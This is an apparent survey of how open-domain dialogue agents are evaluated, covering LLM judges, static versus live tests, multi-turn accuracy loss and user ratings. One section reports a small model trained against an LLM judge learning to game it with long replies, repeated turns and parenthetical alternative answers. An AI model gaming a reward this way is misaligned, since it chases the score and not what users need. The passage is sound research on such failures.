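The Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC) returned to automatic metrics in its eleventh and twelfth editions. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes DSTC11, where metrics had to score single replies and whole conversations in English, Spanish and Chinese. A second task tested whether scores still matched human ratings after the English text was paraphrased. One team combined trained metrics with ChatGPT prompts and learned the weight of each from rated examples.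 On the English conversations, agreement between crowdworkers was close to chance until the organisers brought in workers who had done such tasks before.

DSTC12 focused on whole conversations. Undergraduates talked to six agents, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for about 15 turns on topics such as finding an apartment, then answered survey questions about their own conversations (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). Metrics had to predict these answers for 120 conversations and ten qualities, using only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

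The organisers' baseline, a single prompt to Llama-3-8B, beat both competing teams with an average Spearman correlation of 0.17 with human ratings. That average overstates the agreement because the organisers used absolute values, so a correlation of −0.11 counted as 0.11. With the signs restored, the average is 0.12. The baseline did much better on overall quality, with a correlation of 0.38, although with 120 conversations the confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.52.

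Part of the problem is that the judge and the students were often answering different questions.

| Quality | Question for the student | Question for the judge | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repetition | How repetitive was the agent? | Does it avoid needless repetition? | 0.39 |
| Curiosity | Did it try to get to know you? | Does it explore the topic further? | 0.23 |
| Empathy | Was its empathy genuine? | Does it show understanding and compassion? | 0.06 |
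| Skill | Does it seem skilled? | Is its information accurate and relevant? | −0.10 |
| Trust | Does it seem trustworthy? | Does it seem trustworthy? | −0.11 |

A student who believes that no machine has genuine empathy will give a low score however kind the replies are. But the questions about trust matched and still had the worst correlation of the ten, so better wording would not solve everything. The ratings also came from participants, with only one person rating each conversation. In most of the other studies, outside raters read the same transcript as the judge, so they had more in common with it. The contest can't separate this effect from the weakness of a small model.

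### Right about agents, wrong about conversations

King and Flanigan also checked whether their judge ranked agents as people did. They compared twelve combinations of model and agent design, or 66 pairs, using 30 conversations for each combination. People's naturalness ratings differed significantly for 42 pairs, and the judge ranked all 42 as people did. For coherence, it ranked 43 of 51 pairs correctly (84%), even though its weighted kappa on single conversations was only 0.51.

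Averaging makes this possible. Suppose agent A's conversations deserve a score of 2.4 and agent B's deserve 2.0, and the judge misses each conversation's true score by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. The probability that the judge ranks A above B after reading n conversations with each is

p = Φ(d × √n / (σ × √2))

where d is the difference between the agents, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Now suppose that the judge also likes something about B's style and adds 0.5 to all of B's scores. B's average becomes 2.5, so d changes from 0.4 to −0.1.

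| Conversations per agent | Correct ranking, random errors only | Correct ranking, with a bias towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 46% |
| 30 | 97% | 31% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.3% |

More conversations make a ranking more accurate when the errors are random, but they make the wrong ranking more certain when there is a bias larger than the real difference between agents. Such a bias seems to have affected DSTC12, where every automatic metric in the contest favoured the Mistral agent while the students ranked it much lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this is probably why the metrics did so much worse on the test conversations than on the earlier ones.

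In evaluating their judge, King and Flanigan counted only pairs that people had clearly told apart, which excluded 24 of the 66 pairs for naturalness and 15 for coherence. This limits what developers can conclude from the judge's success, because two versions of one agent would often be among the excluded pairs.

A correct ranking for one quality may also be a poor guide to the ranking for another. Gholami and colleagues ranked nine models twice, by their judge's scores for conversational quality and by the share of requests that the judge considered resolved. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first for quality and second to last for resolved requests. It made few tool calls and wrote fluent answers, which raised its quality scores whether or not the user got what they wanted.

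The second ranking also has a flaw, because the judge saw only the tool results for the current request. If an agent correctly reused a fact from an earlier request, the judge could treat it as unsupported. All nine models did worse on follow-up requests than on the first, and Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the drop comes from this flaw.

### Position, length, style and generosity

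A language model that chooses between two conversations may favour whichever comes first. If it picks the first of two equally good conversations 60% of the time, an agent that always comes first will win 60% of its comparisons with an equally good agent. The evaluator can ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a win only when the model picks the same agent both times. She can also put the same agent on both sides, as Li and colleagues did to check human raters.

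Length is harder to control for. In the voice assistant study, the number of written criteria that models met rose almost linearly with the length of their replies. A longer reply has more chances to include what a criterion asks for, so Gosai and colleagues included some criteria that a reply meets by leaving something out. They also read replies from Google's Gemini models, which scored highest, and concluded that these models understood the conversations better and hadn't gained much from wordiness. That seems plausible for Gemini, but they didn't check the other models in the same way.

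The same researchers did not let the models they were testing act as judges, because earlier work had found that judges favour their own output. In the counselling study, GPT-5-Nano rated its own conversations as well as those of other models, so Meng and colleagues had a second judge, GLM-5, rate the same conversations. GPT-5-Nano gave its own conversations an average of 4.45 out of 5 and GLM-5 gave them 4.69, so Meng and colleagues saw no sign of self-inflation. But GLM-5 also rated the other good models more generously, so the order in which each judge ranked the models is more informative than the scores. GPT-5-Nano ranked itself first, while GLM-5 ranked it second, behind Microsoft's Phi-4, so GPT-5-Nano may still slightly favour its own conversations.

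Both judges scored several qualities too generously to be useful. They gave GPT-5-Nano's conversations average empathy scores of 4.90 and 4.98. When nearly every conversation gets top marks, the scores can't reflect the differences that people see. The experts rated the naturalness of these conversations at only 3.20, while GPT-5-Nano rated it at 4.39. GPT-5-Nano also rated its own adherence to motivational interviewing at 4.71, although only 7% of the counsellor's questions were open and the manual recommends more than 70%. A program that counted question types would have detected this shortfall.

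GLM-5 agreed with the experts more than GPT-5-Nano did on most qualities. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.54 for progress but only 0.03 for empathy. Both judges ranked the same four models above the same two, so an evaluator who checked one judge against the other could have concluded that both were reliable.

### Training an agent to please a judge

Developers also use judges to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where their errors become much more serious. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog. A judge compared each of its replies with the real one and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for containing the same information, the two qualities on which Claude Opus 4.5 had agreed best with people. Opus was too expensive to use throughout training, so the judge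 was another copy of the small model, whose scores had a correlation above 0.5 with Opus's.

The rewards rose steadily to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model could write out its reasoning before replying, but the replies got worse. Two people compared 100 replies from each version with the real human replies, without knowing which were which.

| Version | Share of comparisons won against the human reply | Average log-probability of the human reply |
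|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5% | −3.56 |
| Trained with the judge, no reasoning | 0% | −4.4 |
| Trained with the judge, with reasoning | 0% | −10.2 |
| Trained directly on human replies | 47.25% | −1.72 |
| Trained to reason in ways that make the human reply more probable | 49.75% | −1.24 |

The versions trained with the judge learned to write very long replies, confirm details unnecessarily and ask pointless questions. Some repeated the last few turns word for word, and some put several alternative replies in parentheses, which raised the chance that one would match. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the model learned others.

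Deriu and colleagues had seen the same thing happen with trained metrics, whose correlations with human ratings also hadn't revealed the problem. The small judge had passed a reasonable check against Opus, but the check covered only ordinary replies, and training produced replies that no ordinary agent would write.

Reasoning made the problem worse because it made the model better at whatever goal it was given, which here was a high score from the judge. When the goal was instead to make the human reply more probable, reasoning helped, and people preferred the model's reply to the human one about half the time.

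All of the tricks worked less well on Opus 4.5, which suggests that a stronger judge is harder to fool. But the tricks had evolved against a weaker judge, and Gandhi and colleagues never trained a model against Opus, so they couldn't see which new tricks such a model would have learned.

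## What does testing on fixed conversations miss?

A static evaluation covers only what its contexts contain, whether people or language models give the scores. Adiwardana and colleagues built the Mini-Turing Benchmark, a static evaluation, from 315 opening messages such as "How are you?" They collected these from earlier research on neural conversation and from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which programs try to pass as human. They then added 500 two-turn contexts and 662 three-turn contexts, most or all of which extend the shorter ones, for a total of 1,477.

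"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" illustrates the format of its Mini-Turing Benchmark with similar contexts from outside the benchmark. In the first, someone asks for the other speaker's favourite island. The second adds the answer, "I would say Fiji", and the third adds a question about what is nice there. The agent writes the next message in each case, and five crowdworkers label whether it is sensible and whether it is specific. These labels are used to calculate the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA).

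Because the contexts overlap, the 1,477 replies provide less evidence than replies to 1,477 unrelated contexts would. If every longer context grew out of one of the 315 openings, each opening appears in about 4.7 contexts on average. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between the labels of replies that share an opening, the benchmark is about as precise as one with 850 unrelated contexts.

In the live version, the agent says "Hi!" and a crowdworker talks to it about anything for 14 to 28 turns, labelling each reply along the way. The table compares the two SSA scores.

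| Speaker | Prepared contexts | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 82% | 86% |
| Meena, base version | 72% | 72% |
| DialoGPT | 51% | 48% |
| Cleverbot | 44% | 56% |

Meena does equally well on prepared contexts and in live conversation, but Cleverbot scores 12 points higher in live conversation and overtakes DialoGPT. A developer who tested only on prepared contexts would have wrongly ranked DialoGPT above Cleverbot for live conversation. Most of Cleverbot's gain is in specificity, which rises from 28% to 45%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest two reasons: Cleverbot can steer a live conversation towards topics it handles well, and short conversations contain many greetings and goodbyes, which it also handles well. The first is a real skill that prepared contexts don't measure, but the second means that the live score probably overstates Cleverbot's ability somewhat.

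### Replies that the agent didn't write

When Adiwardana and colleagues asked Meena for its favourite island, it chose Hawaii. In the three-turn context, somebody else had written the earlier answer, Fiji, so Meena had to explain what was nice about it. It replied that Fiji was "just a beautiful place", which the crowdworkers labelled sensible but not specific.

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, measured how much such inherited replies affect agents that play a fictional character. They took five real conversations of more than 20 exchanges, kept the user's messages and the plot events, and rewrote the character's replies in two ways, one vivid and attentive, the other generic and repetitive. Four agents then wrote the next reply at 20 points in each conversation, and a language model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

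| Agent | After good replies | After poor replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |

The ranking barely changes, since Claude and Gemini swap places by only 0.01. But GPT-5.1's lead over DeepSeek grows from 0.37 to 0.84, so the gap between two agents depends heavily on who wrote the earlier replies. Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the judge was reacting to the history instead of the new reply. They showed it the same replies after the other history, and a reply scored 0.16 lower on average after the good history than after the poor one. The agents had therefore written worse replies after the poor history. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the test used five conversations and a model as judge.

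Prepared histories can also make agents look better than they are. In *MT-Eval* (2024), models recalled earlier material and refined earlier work significantly better when the previous replies were human-verified GPT-4 answers than when they were the models' own.

### Faults that build up

In about a third of live conversations, the base version of Meena began to repeat earlier turns towards the end. In one conversation that Adiwardana and colleagues picked as a bad example, the user asks whether Meena has been to India, and it says no, but it would love to go. It says much the same about Japan and then about Paris. When the user asks whether it is lying, it answers that it would love to go to Japan too, and it keeps repeating that sentence whatever the user says. The first two answers would pass any test that judges replies one at a time. The Mini-Turing Benchmark can't detect this repetition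 because Meena writes only one message per context, so it has no earlier messages of its own to repeat.

Adiwardana and colleagues addressed this problem with the rule described earlier, which discards repetitive candidate replies and raised live SSA from 74% to 79%. If a repeated reply scored nothing and its replacement scored the usual 74%, the rule must have replaced about 7% of all replies, or about one in five in the affected conversations. The final version also filtered out offensive replies, so the rule may not account for the whole gain.

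Other agents fail more completely in real conversation. To choose agents for the ABC-Eval study, Finch and colleagues started with six that had done very well in published tests of knowledge, empathy, consistency or general chat. Ten students each held several 30-turn conversations with them and rated the quality from 1 to 5. DukeNet, designed to use knowledge, averaged 1.9 over nine conversations, and CEM, designed for empathy, averaged 1.1 over twelve. The other four averaged between 3.3 and 4.1. Finch and colleagues dropped DukeNet and CEM, although they considered both reasonably good at single replies.

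### Users who can't react

In a recorded conversation, the user's next message is the same whatever the agent says. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, using four programs that answer questions about a text. The usual test uses recorded conversations in which one person asks about a passage they can't see and another answers. The program gets each recorded question and the recorded answers to earlier questions. For comparison, the researchers had crowdworkers question the programs live and had people check the answers. This produced about 15,000 questions and answers.

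The recorded test and live conversations gave different results. GraphFlow beat a simpler program built on BERT in the recorded test (F1 of 64.9 against 63.2), but was right less often in live conversation (81.0% against 82.6%). It still did better live on questions the passage could answer, so its problem was mainly with questions the passage couldn't answer. The best program led the second-best by 2.3 points in the recorded test and by 0.1 live.

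One fix is to replace the recorded answers in the history with the program's own, but then 23% of the recorded questions no longer fit the conversation. In one recording, someone asks for a band's first song, gets its title, and asks, "How did it fare?" If the program says that it can't answer the first question, "it" in the second question refers to nothing. Even so, this test ranked the four programs in the same order as live users did.

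The repair works less well for casual talk, where more than one reply is usually good. Suppose that in the recording, Marta's friend asks whether she and her sister talk often, and Marta answers, "Not since she left." If the agent takes the friend's place and asks when Marta will see her sister next, the recorded answer no longer makes sense, even though the agent's question was reasonable.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

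Users often leave out details and supply them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects accuracy by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One is a math problem about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and needs 60. He gains a net 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will probably be three hours.

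Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, with a language model playing the user and giving each request in pieces over several messages. They describe the result as a fall in performance from 90% to 65%, and the average relative loss across all models and tasks was 39%. Rewording the requests wasn't to blame, because models that got all the pieces in a single bulleted message kept 95% of their original performance. Splitting a request into just two messages was enough to lower performance.

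The models became somewhat less able and much less consistent. Their good attempts at a task were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that the models answered too early, filled the gaps with guesses, and then relied on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the details in a last message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it scored when given the complete request at the start.

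In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are misled by their own words. They took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the last answer again. Among tasks with a right and a wrong answer, 51% of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a second attempt can differ from the first. But in 40 conversations where one small model had done badly, removing its earlier replies raised the average score by 0.36 more than a plain second attempt did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the replies improved the choice of software commands but harmed programming, presumably because the model could no longer see code it still needed.

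Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real users. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that Laban and colleagues' simulated users never correct a wrong guess, as a person often would. Laban and colleagues expect that real conversations may go worse, not better, because their simulated users always supply every detail in the end and never wander off. Both points are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on how soon a user notices the mistake.

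Models from 2026 still have this problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 of the same tasks. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 55% when the request arrived in pieces. It fell to 51% if the user also clarified a detail without changing the request, and to 47% if the user proposed a change and then withdrew it. The table shows two of the models.

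| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, complete request | GPT-5.6 Luna, in pieces | Claude Sonnet 5, complete request | Claude Sonnet 5, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Software commands | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

The loss in programming is small, which the researchers link to progress in coding agents. On the database task, five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% despite quite different strengths, which suggests that the test itself limits the score. This may be because only the last reply counted, so a model that wrote the right query and then ended with a short confirmation may have got no credit.

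Other estimates are lower. Li, Li and colleagues measured losses of 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.19 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1, over six kinds of task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where models could look up documents, Luna scored highest but still lost 5.4 points. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative losses of up to about 30% when users change what they want. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. Claude Opus 4.8 fell less in the study by Gholami and colleagues, from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the third. The later questions in these last two studies may simply be harder, a problem Laban and colleagues avoided by using the same task in both forms.

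Training can reduce this weakness. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75–100% of the lost performance on school mathematics, but it made the smallest model worse at complete requests.

### What people ask an assistant

Test contexts also reflect what their collectors think a conversation is. Adiwardana and colleagues describe theirs as mostly social, with questions about hobbies, feelings, likes and dislikes, and say they left out arithmetic and factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. PersonaChat and DailyDialog, the other standard collections, also consist of casual chat and everyday exchanges.

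People mostly use general assistants for help with tasks. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million. A program sorted the opening requests of a sample of English conversations. About 62% were for assistance or creative writing, 14% for analysis or explanations, 7% for code, 6% for facts and 6% for mathematics. The users' messages were also much longer than in typical tests. They averaged 296 tokens, although a few very long ones raise this figure, compared with 11 for the students in Finch and colleagues' study.

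WildChat's users were not typical, since they had found a free service that required no account. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a later study of ChatGPT's own customers, is more representative. It found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classifies 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing, which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. Only 1.9% of conversations were about relationships, feelings and personal reflections, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. Tutoring accounts for about 10% of messages, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

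A high score on PersonaChat or the Mini-Turing Benchmark is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that mostly explains, advises and drafts. The mismatch matters less for companion agents, whose users want to talk about their day. Casual conversation is not negligible for general assistants either. If the 1.9% share also applies to messages, nearly 50 million of 2.5 billion daily messages would be about feelings and relationships.

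### When prepared contexts are enough

In static tests, every agent replies to the same material, so a developer can compare two versions side by side and see which replies changed. Live conversation doesn't allow this. Static and live results can also match for versions of one agent. The change in sampling that raised Meena's live SSA from 72% to 74% had the same effect on prepared contexts.

Static tests can take more human time than live ones. With five raters for each of 1,477 replies, the Mini-Turing Benchmark takes 7,385 judgments, or about 60 hours at half a minute each. A hundred live conversations of ten minutes each take about 17 hours. Meena's live scores also varied slightly less than its static scores when the researchers repeated the evaluation. Static tests take much less human time when one rater or an LLM judge labels each reply, and they don't require anyone to hold a conversation.

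Fixed conversations are good enough for questions about single replies, such as whether a new version answers first messages more accurately or writes more clumsily than the old one. First replies are a large part of an assistant's work. In WildChat, 59% of conversations consisted of one message and one reply. But conversations averaged 2.5 exchanges, so about 60% of all replies came after the agent's first. Fixed conversations are a much weaker guide to those later replies.

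A developer can reduce some of these problems by taking the contexts from her own users' conversations, with their permission. The topics then match real use, and the earlier replies are in her agent's style. But the old version wrote those replies, so if it made a mistake that the new version would have avoided, the new version still has to continue from that mistake.

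## Do ratings predict how real users respond?

A rating can predict one kind of user response and miss others. Suppose Marta talks to a companion agent about her sister's move to Lisbon and rates the conversation four out of five. She may or may not come back the next evening. If she asked for advice, it may or may not lead to a good result, such as a sensible flight.

### Users' ratings and outside raters' ratings

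Amazon's Alexa Prize has produced many ratings from ordinary users. University teams in this competition build open-domain agents, and anyone who asks their Alexa device for a chat gets one of the agents at random, without being told which. Afterwards, the device asks the user to rate from 1 to 5 how much they would like to talk to the agent again.

Finch and Choi took 100 of these conversations, all with their own team's agent, 20 for each score that users had given. One of them, an expert with more than three years in dialogue research, rated the quality of the conversations. Cohen's kappa between the expert and the users was 0.13 on the five-point scale, which means the expert gave the user's exact score to about 30 conversations, compared with 20 expected by chance. When scores were grouped into low (1–2) and high (3–5), kappa was 0.22, which means they agreed on about 60 conversations,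 compared with 49 expected by chance.

The expert was also harsher, giving 3 top scores where the users gave 20, but this explains only part of the disagreement. On the two-level scale, the expert gave 56 low scores and the users gave 40. Even with those counts, kappa would have been 0.69 if the expert had ranked the conversations in the same order as the users.

The expert also rated seven other qualities, including relevance. Conversations that the expert gave an overall score of 1 averaged 1.94 for relevance, and those given a 5 averaged 4.33. When the conversations were grouped by the users' scores instead, average relevance ranged only from 2.20 to 3.30. A researcher with only the expert's ratings would have concluded that relevance almost determines quality, but part of that link arises because one person gave both scores. Finch and Choi call their analysis preliminary, which is fair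 because it covers one agent and one expert.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) made a larger comparison in *Online vs Offline*. They used 1,920 conversations in which crowdworkers had acted out a happy or unhappy situation with four empathetic agents and then rated them. Three other workers read each conversation and answered the same questions. These readers hardly agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.05 for politeness and 0.11 for overall quality. Across conversations, their scores had a correlation of 0.32 with those of the original crowdworkers. Whether the situation was happy or unhappy also affected the original crowdworkers' ratings but not the readers'.

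Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that readers miss much of what participants experience, but some of the gap between the two groups' ratings must be noise. With an alpha of 0.11, the average of three readers has a reliability of about 0.27, so it could not correlate above roughly 0.52 with anything. GPT-4, following the researchers' instructions for imitating participants, reached a correlation of 0.58 on the same conversations. A participant's opinion is therefore partly visible in the transcript, and a large enough group of readers might find more of it than three did.

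Across the agents' averages, the readers achieved a Pearson correlation of 0.97 but a Spearman correlation of 0.61, which was not significant. They could clearly separate only one of the four agents from the rest, which is enough to produce a high Pearson correlation.

Readers rate some qualities of a conversation less reliably than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation. The reliability of one person's rating was 0.30 for satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about nine readers for satisfaction and 29 for humanness. Humanness may be easier to rate than this suggests, because both speakers were people and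 there was little variation to detect. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the service were so closely correlated that they amounted to one general impression.

Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people in the conversations, so their study measures whether readers agree with each other, not whether they are right. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) tests whether readers are right, but on written posts. Writers labelled the emotions in their own posts, and outsiders labelled the same posts. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, and language models did better than human readers on most emotions.

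This matters for LLM judges because researchers usually check them against readers. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people read 175 pairs of conversations and said which agent the user would have found more satisfying. Two readers of the same pair agreed 47% of the time (kappa 0.19), while readers and LLM judges agreed 59% of the time (kappa 0.34). Ties account for some of this, since readers called a tie in 22% of ratings and the judges rarely did. The judges passed the usual test because they matched readers better than readers matched each other, but both groups were guessing how satisfied someone else would be.

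### Why group averages agree when single ratings don't

The organisers of the Alexa Prize report a far better match in *Conversational AI* (2018). More than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered as judges and talked to 15 agents, which were assigned to them at random, as they were to the public. The employees' ranking of the agents correlated at 0.93 with the public's, though the employees gave scores about 20% lower on average.

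This doesn't contradict Finch and Choi. The employees held their own conversations, so both groups were participant raters, and nobody tested whether outside raters could replace either group. The 20% gap also doesn't affect the correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on how strict a group is.

Averaging explains most of the rest, as it did for ratings of single replies. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports that users' ratings in the same competition had a standard deviation of 1.5 on the five-point scale and that users agreed little with each other. If the agents' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, and two groups of users each give every agent k ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the groups' averages.

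| Ratings per agent from each group | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

Scores from two users who each talk to the same agent once have almost nothing in common, but two groups of a thousand users rank the agents almost identically. The public gave hundreds of thousands of ratings in Amazon's competition. Ji and colleagues object that Amazon did not publish the data or say how many judgments the correlation of 0.93 is based on. With 15 agents, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.98, so the two groups did agree overall, but they could still have disagreed about the order of agents ranked next to each other.

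Venkatesh and colleagues also looked for cheaper measures that rank agents as users do. Annotators marked replies that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate, and an agent's share of such replies correlated at −0.88 with its average rating. The correlation was 0.81 for the median duration of its conversations and 0.73 for the average number of consecutive turns on one subject. The range of topics in its vocabulary had almost no relation to ratings (0.07). A score combining ten measures correlated at 0.66, worse than the error rate alone, probably because it gave equal weight to measures unrelated to the ratings.

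Single ratings were much harder to predict. A program that used the words of the conversation, its length and the agent's response times reached a correlation of only 0.35 on 60,000 conversations. Labelled errors therefore seem reasonable for ranking agents, but not for inferring what any one user thought.

### Who gives a rating

Most users never rate their conversations. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports that fewer than half of the conversations in the 2017 competition ended with a rating. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (Walker, Harmon and colleagues, 2021), which applied the 1997 PARADISE scheme for task dialogue to casual chat, reports that the share was about 20% by 2021.

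Users who rate an agent may not be typical. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users give an agent 3.7 on average, while the 800 who hung up without rating it would have given it 2.5. The published average would be 3.7, but the average across all 1,000 users would be about 2.7. A new version that persuaded more of the disappointed users to rate it would appear worse.

Walker and colleagues studied about 32,000 rated conversations with Athena, an agent from the University of California, Santa Cruz. The average rating was 3.7 and the median 4. Some ratings are hard to understand. In one sample conversation, a student answered Athena's greeting with "good", told it to stop when it asked for a name, and rated the conversation 5. Another student talked for 41 exchanges, said "i don't care" twice about films, and rated the conversation 1. Walker and colleagues left out conversations of fewer than five exchanges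 because they thought these users had not heard enough to judge.

Even so, their best model explained only 13.6% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of about 0.37. That is nearly what Venkatesh and colleagues had reached three years earlier with different methods. Much of a rating probably depends on things the transcript doesn't contain, such as what the user expected and how strictly they score.

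Conversation length was far easier to predict, with 86.5% of the variance explained, and Walker and colleagues suggest that it may be a more reliable signal for training agents. But a quantity can be easy to predict without measuring quality, and the prediction may partly be an artefact. The model's inputs included the share of a user's messages of various types, and a share such as 5/41 reveals how long the conversation was. The models that predicted length best were decision trees of unlimited depth, which are well suited to exploiting such clues.

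### Staying and coming back

Companies that run companion agents often prefer behavioural data to ratings because every user produces it. They usually measure conversation length and retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days.

The length of a conversation correlates only weakly with the user's own rating of it, at 0.134 in Walker and colleagues' data and 0.11 in over 100,000 rated conversations studied by Shalyminov and colleagues. Shalyminov and colleagues also found that length correlated much better with the number of turns in which users praised the agent (0.67), but it also correlated with the number in which they complained (0.49), since a longer conversation has more room for both. Some of the longest conversations consisted of users repeating themselves.

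Length can still be useful as a training signal. Shalyminov and colleagues trained a program to choose among candidate replies, using either ratings or conversation length. They tested how often it preferred a reply that a user had praised to a random one. With equal amounts of data, the program trained on ratings did slightly better (84.7% against 82.4%). But fewer than half of the conversations had a rating, so the program trained on length could use more data, and it reached 87% with the additional data.

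Microsoft's XiaoIce is the best-known agent whose developers aimed for long conversations. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 23 conversation turns per session, more than in conversations between people. XiaoIce's low SSA in the Meena study would not, on its own, have suggested such long sessions.

Zhou and colleagues recognized that conversation length can mislead. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can make a conversation longer because the user has to explain, while a useful skill, such as booking a ticket quickly, makes it shorter. They therefore averaged over one to six months of use, expecting that people would stop talking to an agent that was always bland. This accounts for users who get bored and leave, but not for those who stay too long. XiaoIce's longest text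 conversation lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. The developers added a 30-minute limit per session to protect users' health, so they did not regard a higher value of their own measure as always better.

Longer sessions can even go with fewer return visits. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) analysed the use of Zo, another Microsoft agent. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average. This is only a correlation, and the two groups may simply be different kinds of people.

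Experiments are better evidence, because the developer decides which agent each user gets. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), more than 13,000 people played a fantasy game in which they talked in character with an agent for six turns each. After each round, players could start another or leave, and the researchers recorded the share who continued. They also paid crowdworkers to talk to two of the agents and mark their faults.

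| | Small model (90 million parameters) | Large model (622 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Players who continued | 73.6% | 70.6% |
| Crowdworkers' overall score | 3.67 | 3.69 |
| Replies that contradict the agent | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Replies with the wrong character or place | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Replies off topic | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Replies repetitive or boring | 2.1% | 5.3% |

Paid workers gave the large and small models practically equal overall scores. They labelled more of the large model's replies dull, but found fewer mistakes of every other kind. Players left the large model more often, which matched the dullness labels but not the overall scores. Averaged over several versions, the gap between the two sizes was 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of 0.7. The researchers think players will forgive a mistake if the game is fun but won't put up with boredom. Paid workers have to finish the conversation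 however dull it is, so they may weigh boredom less. The overall scores also came from only about 90 conversations per model, too few to reveal a small difference.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used real users' behaviour to choose an agent's replies. They work at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with agents that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained a second program on millions of past replies to predict whether the user would continue the conversation after each one. The agent then drafted several replies, usually four, and sent the one with the highest score. The researchers randomly assigned users to agents with or without this filter. They first compared conversation length over about twelve hours. For the most promising versions, they then compared return visits over thirty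 days in groups of at least 10,000 new users.

Conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Both figures are relative, so if 10% of users had come back before, about 13% would now. Length and retention improved together here, which supports using conversation length, the quicker measure, to choose which versions to test for retention.

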